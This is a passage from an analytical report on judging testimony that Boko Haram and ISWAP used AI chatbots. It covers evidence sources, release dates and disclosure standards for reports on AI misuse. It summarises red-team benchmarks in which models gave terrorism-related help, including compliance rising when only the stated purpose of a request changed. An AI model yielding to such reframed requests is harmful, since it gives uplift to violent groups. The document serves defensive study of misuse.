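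More witnesses do not help much, because whole units make this mistake together. In the example of the AI unit, the chance of a shared false story was 5%. A shared error about uplift can arise without any boast or rumour, because all the members saw the same sequence of events. If there is a 60% chance that they would all credit AI for gains that came from experience, the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. From a prior of 20%, confidence cannot rise above 29%, even if a thousand members agree.

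Uplift is also a matter of degree. A witness who says "it helped" could mean that AI saved ten minutes or that it made a new kind of attack possible. Confidence in uplift must be lower than confidence in use, because AI can only have helped if the group used it. If the assessor is 83% sure that the group used AI, and sees a 30% chance of real uplift if it did, the chance of uplift is 0.83 × 0.30, or about 25%.

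A technician who had repaired the same kind of radio with and without a chatbot's help would deserve a higher ratio, but only for claims about radio repairs, not for claims about whether the group won more often.

### Are these figures invented precision?

Nobody has measured how often former Boko Haram members repeat a false story together. The 5% was made up, so the 83% calculated from it is no better founded. Once printed, "83%" looks like a finding, and readers may remember it longer than the assumptions behind it. In Samet's study, trained captains given the same words chose very different numbers, so a figure may reflect the assessor as much as the evidence.

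*From Unreliable Sources* responds that the exact values often do not matter. If one explanation is much more probable than the other, as with the matching seven-digit numbers, any sensible estimates will favor the same one. This is true of the numbers, but not of most claims about AI use. When witnesses may share a story and the question is yes-or-no, the explanations are closer in probability, and the answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table gives the highest confidence that any number of agreeing witnesses can produce.

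| Chance of a shared false story | Prior of 5% | Prior of 20% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| 5% | 51% | 83% | 95% |
| 20% | 21% | 56% | 83% |

The figures range from 21% to 99%, which is a good reason not to publish any one of them as a result. The uncertainty exists even without the calculation. An assessor who writes that "multiple former members confirm" an AI unit is also making assumptions about the prior and the chance of a shared story, usually without stating them.

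A researcher can estimate some of the inputs. If interviewers show people a picture of a tool the group could not have had, the share who claim to recognise it gives a rough idea of how often they say yes to please the interviewer. Five out of 20 would suggest 25%, although with so few people the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. This test would detect guesses and courtesy, but not a prepared lie.

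The remaining inputs are still judgements, but writing them down lets two assessors see where they disagree. If one puts the chance of a shared story at 1% and the other at 20%, they need to find out whether the defectors served in the same camp, attended the same meeting or left together. Another ten interviews with the same circle will not settle the matter.

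## What other evidence can confirm or contradict testimony about AI use?

Interviewing more people from the same circle adds little if they may be repeating a shared story, so an assessor needs a different kind of evidence. Evidence of AI use has four main sources, each controlled by different people.

| Evidence | What it records | What it leaves out | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs and company threat reports | Questions, answers, times and payments | Who was really typing, what they did next, and any model running offline | AI companies |
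| Court files and seized devices | Conversations on a suspect's device, and investigators' account of the plot | Groups beyond the reach of police, and cases that never come to court | Police, prosecutors and armies |
| Group publications and forums | What groups tell supporters, and what supporters discuss | Private instruction, and whether anyone acted on the talk | The groups, and the few organisations that monitor them |
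| Model tests | How a model answers a set question | Whether any group ever asked it | Testers and AI companies |

### Provider logs and company threat reports

Chat logs are potentially the best evidence that a group used a chatbot. An entry from 2024 could show when somebody asked how to get a motorcycle over a trench and whether the chatbot's answer was as specific as a former fighter remembers.

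Outsiders mostly learn what is in AI companies' logs from the threat reports the companies publish. In an August 2025 report, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic could describe the tasks the criminal had given Claude because it had the conversations. But companies can report only the misuse they detect. They also choose which cases to describe, and they have more reason to publicise an account they caught than one they missed.

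The public may learn of a missed case only after an attack. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations before the February 2026 mass school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Terrorism analysts Broekaert and Clarke write in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that the company failed to act on them appropriately. The province plans to sue OpenAI for not reporting the activity, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026).

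The companies' risk categories may also affect what they look for. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) found that the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not treat terrorism as a separate risk, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists among those who might seek chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three companies prohibit terrorist use, and a team can investigate it without a separate category. Still, a fighter's questions about fuel or engine repair would not fit the dangers these frameworks emphasise.

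Companies could check several of the claims that former Boko Haram members made to Juelich:

- **Paid subscriptions.** A payment leaves a date and a billing country, and the record may outlast the conversations.
- **Specialist units.** One account might be open on several devices, with questions about vehicles, captured weapons and drones arriving on the same day.
- **Refusals.** Logs would show how often the chatbot refused, and whether users then got an answer.
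- **Better results.** Logs cannot show who won a battle, but a user who came back to complain that the advice had failed would leave a record of it. Interviews may miss such failures.

A company could also count the accounts it linked to armed groups, though the total would be a minimum.

It is unclear whether any company has run these checks. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with the police when it detects misuse. Anthropic described its automated safeguards and threat intelligence teams, and Google commented on how useful the responses were. None of these comments, as reported, mentions a search for accounts matching the interviews. Companies may have searched and kept the results private, perhaps because police or intelligence agencies asked them to.

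If the company searched its logs and found nothing, that would prove little. Islamic State operatives reportedly supplied ISWAP's laptops and paid subscriptions, and Chow reports that the laptops had a VPN, which hides a user's location by routing the connection through another place. The company might therefore see a subscription bought in one country and used from another, with no sign of Nigeria. Twenty people sharing that subscription would appear in the log as one customer.

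How much a search that finds nothing should count against testimony depends on how likely it was to find evidence if the testimony were true. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a faction used a certain chatbot, and the company searches for suspicious accounts in northeast Nigeria. If the faction used disguised foreign accounts, the search might have had only a 10% chance of finding them, so finding nothing lowers the assessor's confidence only to 78%. If the company instead had an account name from a captured laptop, and a 90% chance of finding matching conversations had the claim been true, finding nothing would lower confidence to 29%.

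The second search also becomes less reliable as time passes. OpenAI, for example, normally erases a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it, so questions that a user asked in 2024 and soon deleted may have been gone long before Juelich published. No company has logs for a model that runs on the user's own computer. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a Combating Terrorism Center journal article on terrorist misuse of AI, points out that such a model needs no account and has no provider who could withdraw it.

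### Court files and seized devices

A seized phone can link a conversation to a person, which a company's log often cannot. Prosecutors may also have the suspect's purchases, messages and movements, so they can compare what he asked with what he did. In the Vienna case that Broekaert and Clarke describe, Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser in April 2025. They found ChatGPT conversations containing violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but no imminent plot. This evidence supports the claim that he used AI, but not a claim that AI brought him close to an attack.

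The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague published the broadest recent review, *Tell me how to make a bomb*, on 28 October 2026. The review reports at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, but it also describes an analysis of twelve violent plots supported by chatbots. Without a list of the cases in each total, it is safer to cite "about a dozen".

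Those plots can't directly test the Boko Haram accounts, because the review covers other regions. It also covers operational use, not the many sympathisers who make propaganda with AI. The dozen cases make it more believable that people planning violence turn to chatbots, but a teenager asking questions at home is little evidence of whether a Nigerian insurgency has a staffed AI unit. ICCT also cites Juelich's study as background, so its general conclusions are not fully independent of the interviews. It quotes the militants as saying "[they] use it a lot", while ADF Magazine gives the quote as "We used it a lot." The brackets disclose the change from "we" to "they" but not the change from past to present tense, which matters because most of the accounts end in 2024.

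The most widely cited case involving an organised cell comes from India, where a car bomb near Delhi's Red Fort killed 11 people in November 2025. The following May, India's National Investigation Agency filed a 7,500-page charge sheet, which Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) summarises from an Economic Times report. The agency alleges that a member of an al-Qaeda offshoot, described as its in-house engineer, asked ChatGPT about building improvised rockets. Small Wars Journal dates the bombing to November 2024, but CSIS and McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, give 2025. The date affects which version of ChatGPT the engineer could have used.

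A charge sheet contains allegations, and the weight of this one depends on where the ChatGPT detail came from. If investigators found the conversations on the man's phone, or OpenAI supplied them, the evidence does not rely on his word. If he described them under questioning, the detail is detainee testimony in an official document. He also demonstrated his methods to the agency's bomb disposal experts, according to Small Wars Journal. That is good evidence of skill, but he could have learned it elsewhere, and CSIS notes that he allegedly used YouTube as well.

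Even if every allegation is true, the case provides little evidence about uplift. The questions reported from the charge sheet were about rockets, but the people in Delhi died in a car bombing. Small Wars Journal describes the questions as part of a plot that killed eleven people, so readers could easily think the chatbot helped kill them.

Court files also arrive late. *Guardrails Under Test* calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier, and only the cases that led to charges. There are few public court files from northeast Nigeria. If the Nigerian army has captured an ISWAP laptop containing chatbot conversations, the army and its intelligence partners decide who sees them. An assessor would learn more from one such laptop, with a clear record of when and where soldiers took it, than from many further interviews.

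Lists of incidents combine cases like these, and each entry is only as reliable as the original evidence. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, tracks more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. It links the cases to at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. That figure counts the deaths in the attacks, so it does not measure how many people would have survived without AI.

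*Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), from another monitor hosted by the OECD, describes the group's use of chatbots as having "directly improved their operational capabilities". The summary is labelled as AI-generated and draws on press coverage from the day after Juelich published. An assessor who found it in a database could mistake it for a second source, but it relies on the same interviews and omits the caution about uplift.

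### What groups publish and what supporters discuss

Members of a group write its guidance for their own side, so they have no interrogator or researcher to please. But they still have an image to protect, and they know that intelligence agencies read what they publish.

Broekaert and Clarke followed Islamic State's online network as it took up AI. In August 2023, Qimam Electronic Foundation, an unofficial outlet that supports the group, published advice on using ChatGPT safely. After the attack on Crocus City Hall in Moscow in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Other supporters argued over whether Muslims could use tools trained on unbelievers' data. Later videos showed the presenter with a blurred face, apparently to avoid a religious prohibition on imitating living beings.

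In June 2025, *Voice of Khorasan*, the magazine of the Islamic State branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, published official advice declaring AI use a personal religious duty for every Muslim. The publishers soon withdrew that ruling as a mistake, and some researchers think that other jihadists had mocked it. The rest of the article stayed in circulation, and the next issue returned to the subject. Broekaert and Clarke found the advice amateurish. It suggested, for example, asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion business. According to a detection tool, a passage urging readers to adopt AI appeared to be entirely AI-generated.

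Neither issue of Islamic State's magazine discussed planning attacks. But the magazine is for the public, and a group would have good reason not to print the contents of a secret training course there. Someone who knew Islamic State only through the magazine might conclude that its members used AI for translation and small business ideas.

The order of events is harder to reconcile with what Juelich heard. Broekaert and Clarke argue that Islamic State's innovations often start with fighters or supporters and reach official propaganda only after they have worked. Juelich's interviewees described the opposite. They said operatives from the wider movement brought laptops to ISWAP from about 2023, roughly two years before the magazine's article. Both accounts could be true if the group taught trusted commanders in private while its public outlets were still deciding whether AI was permissible.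 According to CSIS, the Khorasan branch reportedly held AI courses for its propaganda staff as early as 2023. Those courses were for a different branch and a different job, so they make training in Nigeria more plausible without confirming it.

Supporters are more candid in forums, but it is harder to know who they are. On a messaging server that Islamic State supporters run, Broekaert and Clarke saw users discussing the use of chatbots for explosives, cyberattacks and drones. Most of the drone discussion they saw was ideas, and none of it included a working result, but they could not tell whether users shared more in private channels. Some users recommended models that run on a personal computer, partly because no company could report the people using them. In a June analysis that DW quotes, Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, of the anti-extremism organisation Moonshot, described seeing extremists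 exchange prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Extremists elsewhere therefore also share subscriptions, as Boko Haram's units reportedly did.

Researchers who monitor forums see only the people who choose to post. Those people may be teenagers, fantasists or undercover officers, and may never have met a commander. Boko Haram's fighters could be using chatbots every day without mentioning it in any forum that researchers follow.

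Claims based on outside observation can also sound more certain when others repeat them. Two researchers studying drones flown by JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, suggested that the group may already be using AI to modify the drones. Broekaert and Clarke keep the "may" and ask for more evidence, but DW reported that the researchers believe the group has used AI.

### What a model test measures

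Testing a chatbot is often the quickest way to check whether a former fighter's story is possible. If every version available in 2024 always refused a certain kind of request, a claim that the chatbot answered easily would need an explanation. If the versions often answered, the story could be true, but the test would not show that anyone in Nigeria had made the request.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (1 July 2026) announced a benchmark of 27 models. The testers sent requests based on real terrorist cases and graded nearly 2,500 responses. About a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what an ordinary web search would find. The models refused outright in 57% of responses, and in another 15% they began by refusing but then supplied the content. When the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

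The nearly 2,500 responses come to about 90 per model. The testers covered 26 of roughly 150 kinds of misuse and asked each question with three different stated purposes, so each model answered little more than one underlying question per kind. That is enough to show a pattern across all the models but weak evidence for ranking them. All the questions were in English, with no follow-ups. Tech Against Terrorism calls the result a conservative minimum, since real users can ask again. However, two of the 27 models were versions whose safety training someone had deliberately removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which raises the average.

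In *Guardrails Under Test*, testers judged whether an answer gave uplift by running equivalent web searches and grading the difference between the answer and what a competent person could have found in a similar time. This is one of the few attempts to measure what someone could have done without AI. But Boko Haram also had manuals, foreign instructors and engineers who had built bombs for years. An answer that beats a web search might still add nothing for an experienced technician, while a simple explanation could help a new recruit a lot.

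Members also told Juelich that they moved between tools. If each of six chatbots gave usable help a third of the time, and their answers were independent, the chance that at least one would help with a given request would be 1 − (2/3)⁶, or about 91%. But companies tend to block the same subjects, and if all six chatbots always answered or failed together, the chance would stay at a third. The real figure is somewhere between, so a report that "the AI" usually answered could be true even if most attempts with individual chatbots failed.

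The age of the models limits this comparison most. Tech Against Terrorism ran its tests in 2026, but the interviewees mostly described AI use in 2023 and 2024. *Generating Terror*, a 2024 West Point study, sent 2,250 requests to five platforms, and according to Heath, safeguards failed at meaningful rates. That study is closer in time to the testimony and fits the interviewees' mixture of refusals and answers. Outsiders can make a more exact check by downloading old versions of open models such as DeepSeek's, but only the companies can rerun retired versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, if they have kept them.

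Results also change with the definition of failure. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five of more than 130 models failed Tech Against Terrorism's expanded test. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave a single complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. July's figure of "a third" was a share of responses, not models, so comparing it with October's "three in five" doesn't show that models had become less safe.

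In another test, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence, and eight of ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). This test is no better evidence about armed groups, since nobody in it belonged to one.

People confuse tests with evidence of use. The summary above McElroy's article credits a Tech Against Terrorism "model" with finding that the Delhi cell had researched bomb-making on ChatGPT. A benchmark could not have found that. The allegation came from the Indian investigation, and Tech Against Terrorism could have learned of it while compiling its tracker of public cases.

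### Do the dates fit?

Release dates are an easy way to check testimony, and no armed group or company can change them to support its account. Former members named six tools, which were released to the public at different times.

| Tool | First public access | When access widened |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | iPhone app in Nigeria from May 2023 |
| Gemini | March 2023, as Bard, in the US and UK | More than 180 countries and territories in May 2023 |
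| Claude | July 2023, in the US and UK | 95 countries in October 2023 |
| Meta AI | September 2023, in the US | Nigeria and other countries from April 2024 |
| Grok | Late 2023, for paying users of the social network X | Free to all X users in December 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Downloadable models from November 2023, and a website by 2024 | Phone app in January 2025 |

The first training reportedly took place in about 2023, when ChatGPT was already available. A former commander's memory of seeing OpenAI's logo there is consistent with that date, though anyone inventing a class on chatbots would probably have chosen the same company. A witness who described all six tools at a session in early 2023 would be wrong, because some had not yet been released. The published accounts do not make this error, because they list the tools without saying when members used each one.

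Whether a service was officially available in Nigeria is a weaker check, because a VPN could have let trainers open Claude or Meta AI before either reached the country, and a foreign subscription could have given them Grok. But someone who says he used Meta AI on an ordinary Nigerian phone in 2023, without a VPN, has the date or the name of the service wrong.

The mention of DeepSeek needs the closest look because DeepSeek became famous worldwide only in January 2025, after most of the interviewees had lost touch with the groups. Its website and downloadable models existed earlier, so use in 2024 is possible, but few people outside the industry had heard of it. The mention most likely came from one of the few interviewees who could describe 2025, though someone who left in 2024 may have added a name he had heard on the news before his interview. Juelich's transcripts may settle this if they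 show how many people mentioned DeepSeek and whether they had used it themselves.

Attack records raise a similar problem for claims about drones. ASIS International reports that some former members had used AI to improve armed drones, and quotes a passage on coordinated drone attacks at several sites. In late December 2024, ISWAP attacked an army base at Wajiroko in Borno State, its first armed drone attack to attract wide attention. Members who had left by then could have seen experiments and preparations but not a later campaign. Anyone who credits AI with the campaign should be able to name a specific attack, and whoever described it to Juelich should have been in the group when it happened.

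The Nigerian army could test the motorcycle story. It knows which bases had trenches, when attackers failed to cross them and when they succeeded. If its reports showed no attack in which motorcycles jumped a trench, the story would be doubtful. A report of such an attack would give researchers a date to compare with the release dates above.

### Are terrorist groups cautious adopters?

Sceptics would expect little AI use, whatever former fighters say. CSIS explains that terrorist groups are often conservative, because a new weapon that fails can expose a network and waste scarce money. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and a group with reliable methods has little reason to risk an untested one. Many groups also lack engineers or lose them. Broekaert and Clarke write that Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end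 of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers were dying.

Juelich's findings conflict less sharply with this prevailing view than HSToday suggests. CSIS expects groups to adopt tools that are already commercially available and widespread, and chatbots are both. A bad answer about fuel or spare parts also does little harm, unlike a mistake with a new explosive. The sceptics' reasons are therefore consistent with fighters quickly adopting chatbots for everyday problems, but make it less likely that fighters would trust them in tasks where a mistake could kill.

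*Guardrails Under Test* accepts most of the sceptical case, but argues that if terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, accessible and easy to adapt, a downloadable model without safety training is close to ideal for them. This is a good argument about what groups might choose, but it is not evidence that they have chosen it. The tools that Juelich's interviewees named were mostly ordinary commercial services. A downloadable model also needs a capable computer and someone who can maintain it, which a unit in the bush may find harder than paying for an account.

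The same article acknowledges that organisations are usually slow to benefit from AI because they have to reorganise their work around it, and finds no sign that terrorist groups are quicker. Former Boko Haram members described this kind of reorganisation, with specialist staff, training and rules on who could ask questions. If they are right, the group did within about two years what many businesses find difficult. The claim that its factions had organised AI units therefore needs stronger support than the claim that some fighters used a chatbot.

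The sceptical view also rests on limited evidence, largely public cases and propaganda, where secret use is least likely to appear. Broekaert and Clarke say that the small number of documented plots reflects how little outsiders can see. That is a reason not to treat a short list of cases as proof of slow adoption, but it doesn't show how many cases are missing or justify using one movement's experience to fill the gap.

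Juelich's interviewees and the sceptics are closer on the results of AI use. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI may give attackers information faster but is unlikely to make an attack succeed by itself. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, agreed that a determined person will eventually find most information, and stressed that AI makes finding it faster and easier. Juelich's interviewees mostly described that kind of help too. They and the sceptics disagree mainly over how quickly and thoroughly Boko Haram organised itself to use AI.

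## What standards should AI misuse reporting adopt?

Most people who hear the claim that Boko Haram has AI units will hear it from a news story, a company statement or an incident database. No common rule requires the writers to state how many people made the claim or how those people knew. Intelligence agencies, human rights investigators and courts have rules for handling testimony, and the OECD has a form for reporting AI incidents. These were designed for other purposes, but a standard for reporting AI misuse could borrow from all of them.

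### Rules for intelligence analysts

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets rules for analysts across the US intelligence agencies, including *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, and *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206. National Intelligence University traces the analytic standards to the September 11 attacks and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, for which Curveball was a main source. In 2004 Congress responded by requiring checks on whether intelligence reports properly expressed their uncertainties.

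Under ICD 206, analysts describe a source when its quality affects a judgement. The description can cover the source's access, motives, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and whether anyone has validated it. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of all the sources, including which matter most and which meaningfully support or contradict one another. An analyst who followed this advice might replace "multiple former members described an AI unit" with a summary like this one, which uses invented figures: "Two commanders described a unit they had worked with. Four fighters had heard of it. All six left by the end of 2024, and three of them escaped together."

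Analysts must also cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. An analyst who reads about the Boko Haram interviews in the press, for example, would cite Juelich's report.

Reports on AI misuse should follow the reasoning standards in ICD 203, which require analysts to separate what their sources reported from their own assumptions and conclusions, consider other explanations, and name findings that would change their minds. For example, an analyst who concluded that AI caused ISWAP's switch to smaller attacks would have to consider the group's heavy losses as a possible cause and say what kind of attack record would count against the AI explanation.

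The directive also defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" as 80 to 95%. Analysts must state their confidence, which reflects the strength of the evidence, in a separate sentence from the likelihood of the event. The two often differ when the evidence is testimony. An assessor might think it likely that a faction had an AI unit but have low confidence in that judgement because every witness came from one camp.

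Researchers outside government can work this way. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) used a similar British scale and judged it likely that AI-assisted planning would lead terrorists to attempt attacks more often and succeed more often. They separately reported moderate confidence, because documented plots provide some evidence but their forecast also covers more autonomous systems. They cautioned that "likely" described whether a rate would rise, not by how much. Claims about uplift need the same caution, because "AI very likely improved the group's bombs" could refer to a trivial improvement.

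AI misuse reporting should not copy ICD 203's use of undefined confidence levels. The 2007 version required analysts to give a level of confidence but did not define the levels, and National Intelligence University found that agencies used them inconsistently. The 2015 text lists factors that confidence can depend on, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but still does not define "high" or "low". *IC Analytic Standards* reports that ODNI revised the directive again in June 2023. A public report can avoid the problem by always giving the reason for its confidence level.

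ICD 206 has a larger problem for public use, because agencies must remove the sourcing information before they publish a product. This protects informants but leaves the public unable to judge the conclusion. Reports on AI misuse should usually keep the sourcing and remove the technical details that could help an attacker.

### Rules for investigators and courts

The Berkeley Protocol, which the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office released in 2020, sets standards for investigations that use public online material. Investigators record where and when they found an item, preserve a copy, document everyone who handles it, and check both its source and its content. They also calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. These steps suit forum posts and propaganda videos about AI, which often disappear. The protocol does not cover AI providers'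 logs because they are not public, but a company could preserve them in the same way. The protocol is much less helpful for interviews with armed group members.

The Méndez Principles of 2021, named after former UN special rapporteur on torture Juan Méndez, advise officials to conduct interviews using rapport and legal safeguards instead of coercion. An assessor could use them to ask whether a detainee had access to a lawyer, whether anyone recorded the session, and who else was in the room. If nobody knows, assessors should say so in the published account. Following the principles doesn't guarantee that a statement is true, because a detainee who has been treated well can still repeat rumors about chatbots heard in camp.

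International criminal tribunals rarely exclude testimony just because nothing supports it. The International Criminal Court's rules forbid judges to require corroboration as a matter of law. Judges at the tribunal for Rwanda could rely on a single witness and admit hearsay, but they treated accomplices' testimony with caution because accomplices may hope to gain by blaming someone else. Testimony from members of the accused's own organisation often raises the same concern.

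Courts can be this open because of their other rules. Defence lawyers question the witness, judges must explain their findings in writing, and an appeal court can overturn them. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty also requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that may damage the credibility of their own case. Combs found that, even with these protections, most of the Rwanda witnesses she studied had contradicted an earlier account. Newspaper readers have no cross-examination to rely on when they judge a former fighter's account. The disclosure rule is the easiest to apply to AI misuse reporting, where it would mean publishing the checks that failed alongside those that succeeded.

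### What the OECD form leaves out

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents a form with 29 criteria for governments and others to use. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the person submitting the report, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. None of the 29 covers the type of evidence, its quality or whether anyone has corroborated it.

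Two of the mandatory fields come close to recording what kind of source a report relies on. The box for supporting material accepts text, links and uploaded files, but has no label to distinguish a seized phone's contents from a news story about an interview. The form also records how the submitter is connected to the incident. One option covers people with "partial or substantial knowledge" of it, with first-hand knowledge and research as examples, so a witness and an academic who had read about the event would tick the same option. If Juelich submitted a report, the form would record her connection to the incident but have no field for the commander's.

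The date of the incident and the name and version of the AI system are optional, although they are among the details an assessor most needs to check testimony against provider logs and release dates.

The form's severity options are also a poor fit for a former fighter's uncorroborated claim that harm has already happened. In the OECD's terms, an incident has led to harm and a hazard could plausibly do so, but this claim is neither a proven incident nor just a future possibility. A submitter could choose "other" and explain, but the form has no standard way to mark an event as alleged.

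The OECD's own incident monitor shows what can happen without such a marker. Its AI-generated entry on Boko Haram lists death among the harms and classifies the matter as an incident because the group's use of AI had "directly contributed to harm, including fatalities and successful attacks". The entry omits that the evidence came from interviews with former members. The site warns users not to treat its contents as the OECD's official view, but a researcher who downloads thousands of entries could easily miss this warning.

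Perset and colleagues expect other organisations to adapt the form and make more criteria mandatory. A small, useful change would be to add a criterion recording whether the evidence was testimony, a seized device, provider logs, a court finding, a group's publication or a model test. For testimony, a second criterion could record whether the speaker witnessed the event.

### Exclude it, follow it up or grade it

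An organisation that receives uncorroborated testimony can leave it out of its assessment, use it only as a lead for further checks, or include it with a grade.

Leaving out uncorroborated testimony is the simplest rule to apply and the hardest to abuse. Readers tend to forget caveats, and a vivid story keeps influencing them after it has been discredited. The New York Times would not have had to retract its material on Chaudhry if it had insisted on outside evidence of his killings. The rule also removes any reward for inventing stories about AI, which matters now that people in northeast Nigeria may know what visiting researchers want to hear.

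But companies and armies often hold the missing corroboration and have chosen not to release it. Under a strict exclusion rule, a company could keep testimony about its product out of public assessments by not searching its logs. Assessors would also have to rely on propaganda and the worst-case speculation that CSIS describes.

Companies can avoid much of this by using testimony only as a lead. Police follow up anonymous tips that they could not present in court. A former technician who remembers an account name, a payment or a month gives a company something to search for, and a mistaken lead wastes little more than an analyst's time. Hussein Kamil's revelations about VX were useful as leads because later evidence supported them.

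Nobody has to follow up on a lead from testimony or report having done so, and the public still cannot tell whether any AI company searched for the accounts that Juelich's interviewees described. Officials who have heard the testimony may also act on it privately, so it can influence decisions without anyone having to defend its quality.

The third policy makes that influence visible. Readers see both the claim and its weaknesses, and an assessor can change the grade when new evidence arrives. The intelligence directives take broadly this approach, and so do the tribunals, though they give written reasons instead of a grade. Of the three policies, this is also the only one under which an honest witness whose account nobody can check gets a fair hearing.

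Critics of grading can point out that officers who used the Admiralty code often failed to judge a source's reliability (the letter) separately from the information's credibility (the number). People also tend to drop the grade when they repeat a claim, and a precise-looking label can make a weak claim seem more scientific. A single grade for a whole study would be worse still, because the claims in it differ so much in strength.

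On balance, the best policy is to include testimony, provided that each claim is graded with a short written description of its evidence. "One speaker, second-hand, no outside check" is harder to misread than "C3" and short enough for a journalist to copy. Testimony should also be treated as a lead as soon as someone hears it. Reports should still exclude uncorroborated testimony when putting a figure on uplift.

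### A proposed disclosure list

The proposed list below draws on the source descriptions in ICD 206, the tribunals' rule on disclosing damaging evidence, and the faults that Khalil found in studies of former extremists. A researcher, company or journalist would complete it for each main claim, not once for a whole study.

Careful researchers already publish the required details. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) studied volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, local aid groups working during a civil war. The researchers conducted 15 online interviews in August and September 2026, 14 in Arabic and one in English. The interviews lasted about 45 to 60 minutes each and were recorded with permission. The researchers deliberately chose nine volunteers who had used AI in their work and six who had not, from areas under different armed actors. Because they included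 non-users, they could ask why some people did not use AI.

Former fighters have more to hide than aid volunteers, but researchers have published similar details about former Boko Haram members they interviewed. Khalil and colleagues' study of Operation Safe Corridor (RESOLVE Network, 2022) reports that the 13 interviewees were men aged 20 to 34, that six were minors when they first became involved, and that the researchers picked them for their different roles in the group.

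Juelich's report also has a section on research design and methods, which takes up 13 minutes of the two-and-a-half-hour audio version by Askwho Casts AI, *God has helped us, and so will AI*. But news stories and databases repeat single claims from a study and leave out most of the details in its methods section, as the conflicting dates for Juelich's interviews show.

The motorcycle story shows how easily the number of witnesses can change between reports. The Decoder attributes it to one former ISWAP commander, whom it calls Munzir, presumably a pseudonym. Leadership, a Nigerian newspaper, attributes it to one former Boko Haram commander. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* attributes it to "former commanders". Both Nigerian outlets were summarising the same New York Times article, so the plural is probably a slip, but it turns one witness into several.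 The table shows how an assessor could complete the list from press accounts.

| What to state | Entry for the motorcycle story |
|---|---|
| The claim and its kind | ISWAP fighters asked AI how to jump a trench (AI was used), and this helped them succeed (it improved results) |
| Number of speakers | Probably one |
| Whether the speaker saw it | He knew of the failed attack and the later success. Unclear whether he saw anyone consult the chatbot |
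| How the researcher reached him | Not given for this speaker |
| Custody and payment | Former member. Any programme he was in, and any payment, not given |
| Language and recording | Not given |
| Dates | Interview probably in 2025 or 2026. Date of the attack not given |
| Checks that supported the claim | None reported |
| Checks that failed, or that nobody made | No failed checks reported. No published comparison with army records, provider logs or the memories of people who lived in the camp |
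| Other explanations | A film supplied the idea and the fighters practised repeatedly. Eighteen reportedly died |

Juelich's notes could probably fill several of the gaps, but the table already supports a fair summary: "One former ISWAP commander said fighters consulted AI while learning to jump a trench on motorcycles. Nobody has published an independent check of his account, and it does not show whether they would have succeeded without AI."

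An assessor using the wording of ICD 203 might add, "It is likely that members consulted a chatbot about the jump. Confidence in this judgement is low, because it depends on one speaker." That judgement concerns use, and the account gives no basis for a similar one about uplift, so the assessor should not make one.

The language entry deserves the most effort in a new study. A useful entry might read "Hausa, through an interpreter, speaker said *na'ura* (machine)".

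### Matching the evidence to the action

How much evidence is enough depends on what someone intends to do with it. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *B* the benefit of acting if it is true, and *C* the harm of acting if it is false. Acting is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

A single witness can justify a search of provider logs but not a public accusation, because a search helps more if the claim is true and does less harm if it is false. With invented figures, suppose a search would bring 20 units of benefit if the claim were true and waste one unit of effort if it were false. The search is worthwhile if the claim has more than about a 5% chance of being true (1 ÷ 21). Publicly accusing a named company's product of helping a terrorist group might bring 5 units of benefit if the claim were true and do 20 units of harm if it were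 false, so the accuser should be more than 80% sure.

When investigators decide whether to act on testimony immediately, they should count only the benefits they would lose by waiting. If companies delete records within weeks, it is worth asking them right away to preserve the relevant accounts. Publishing an accusation can usually wait until those accounts have been searched.

The probability must also be for the claim that justifies the action. A government that restricts chatbots on the grounds that they make terrorists more effective needs evidence of uplift, and good evidence that fighters used chatbots is not enough. The table gives a proposed minimum for each action.

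| Action | Claim it depends on | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|
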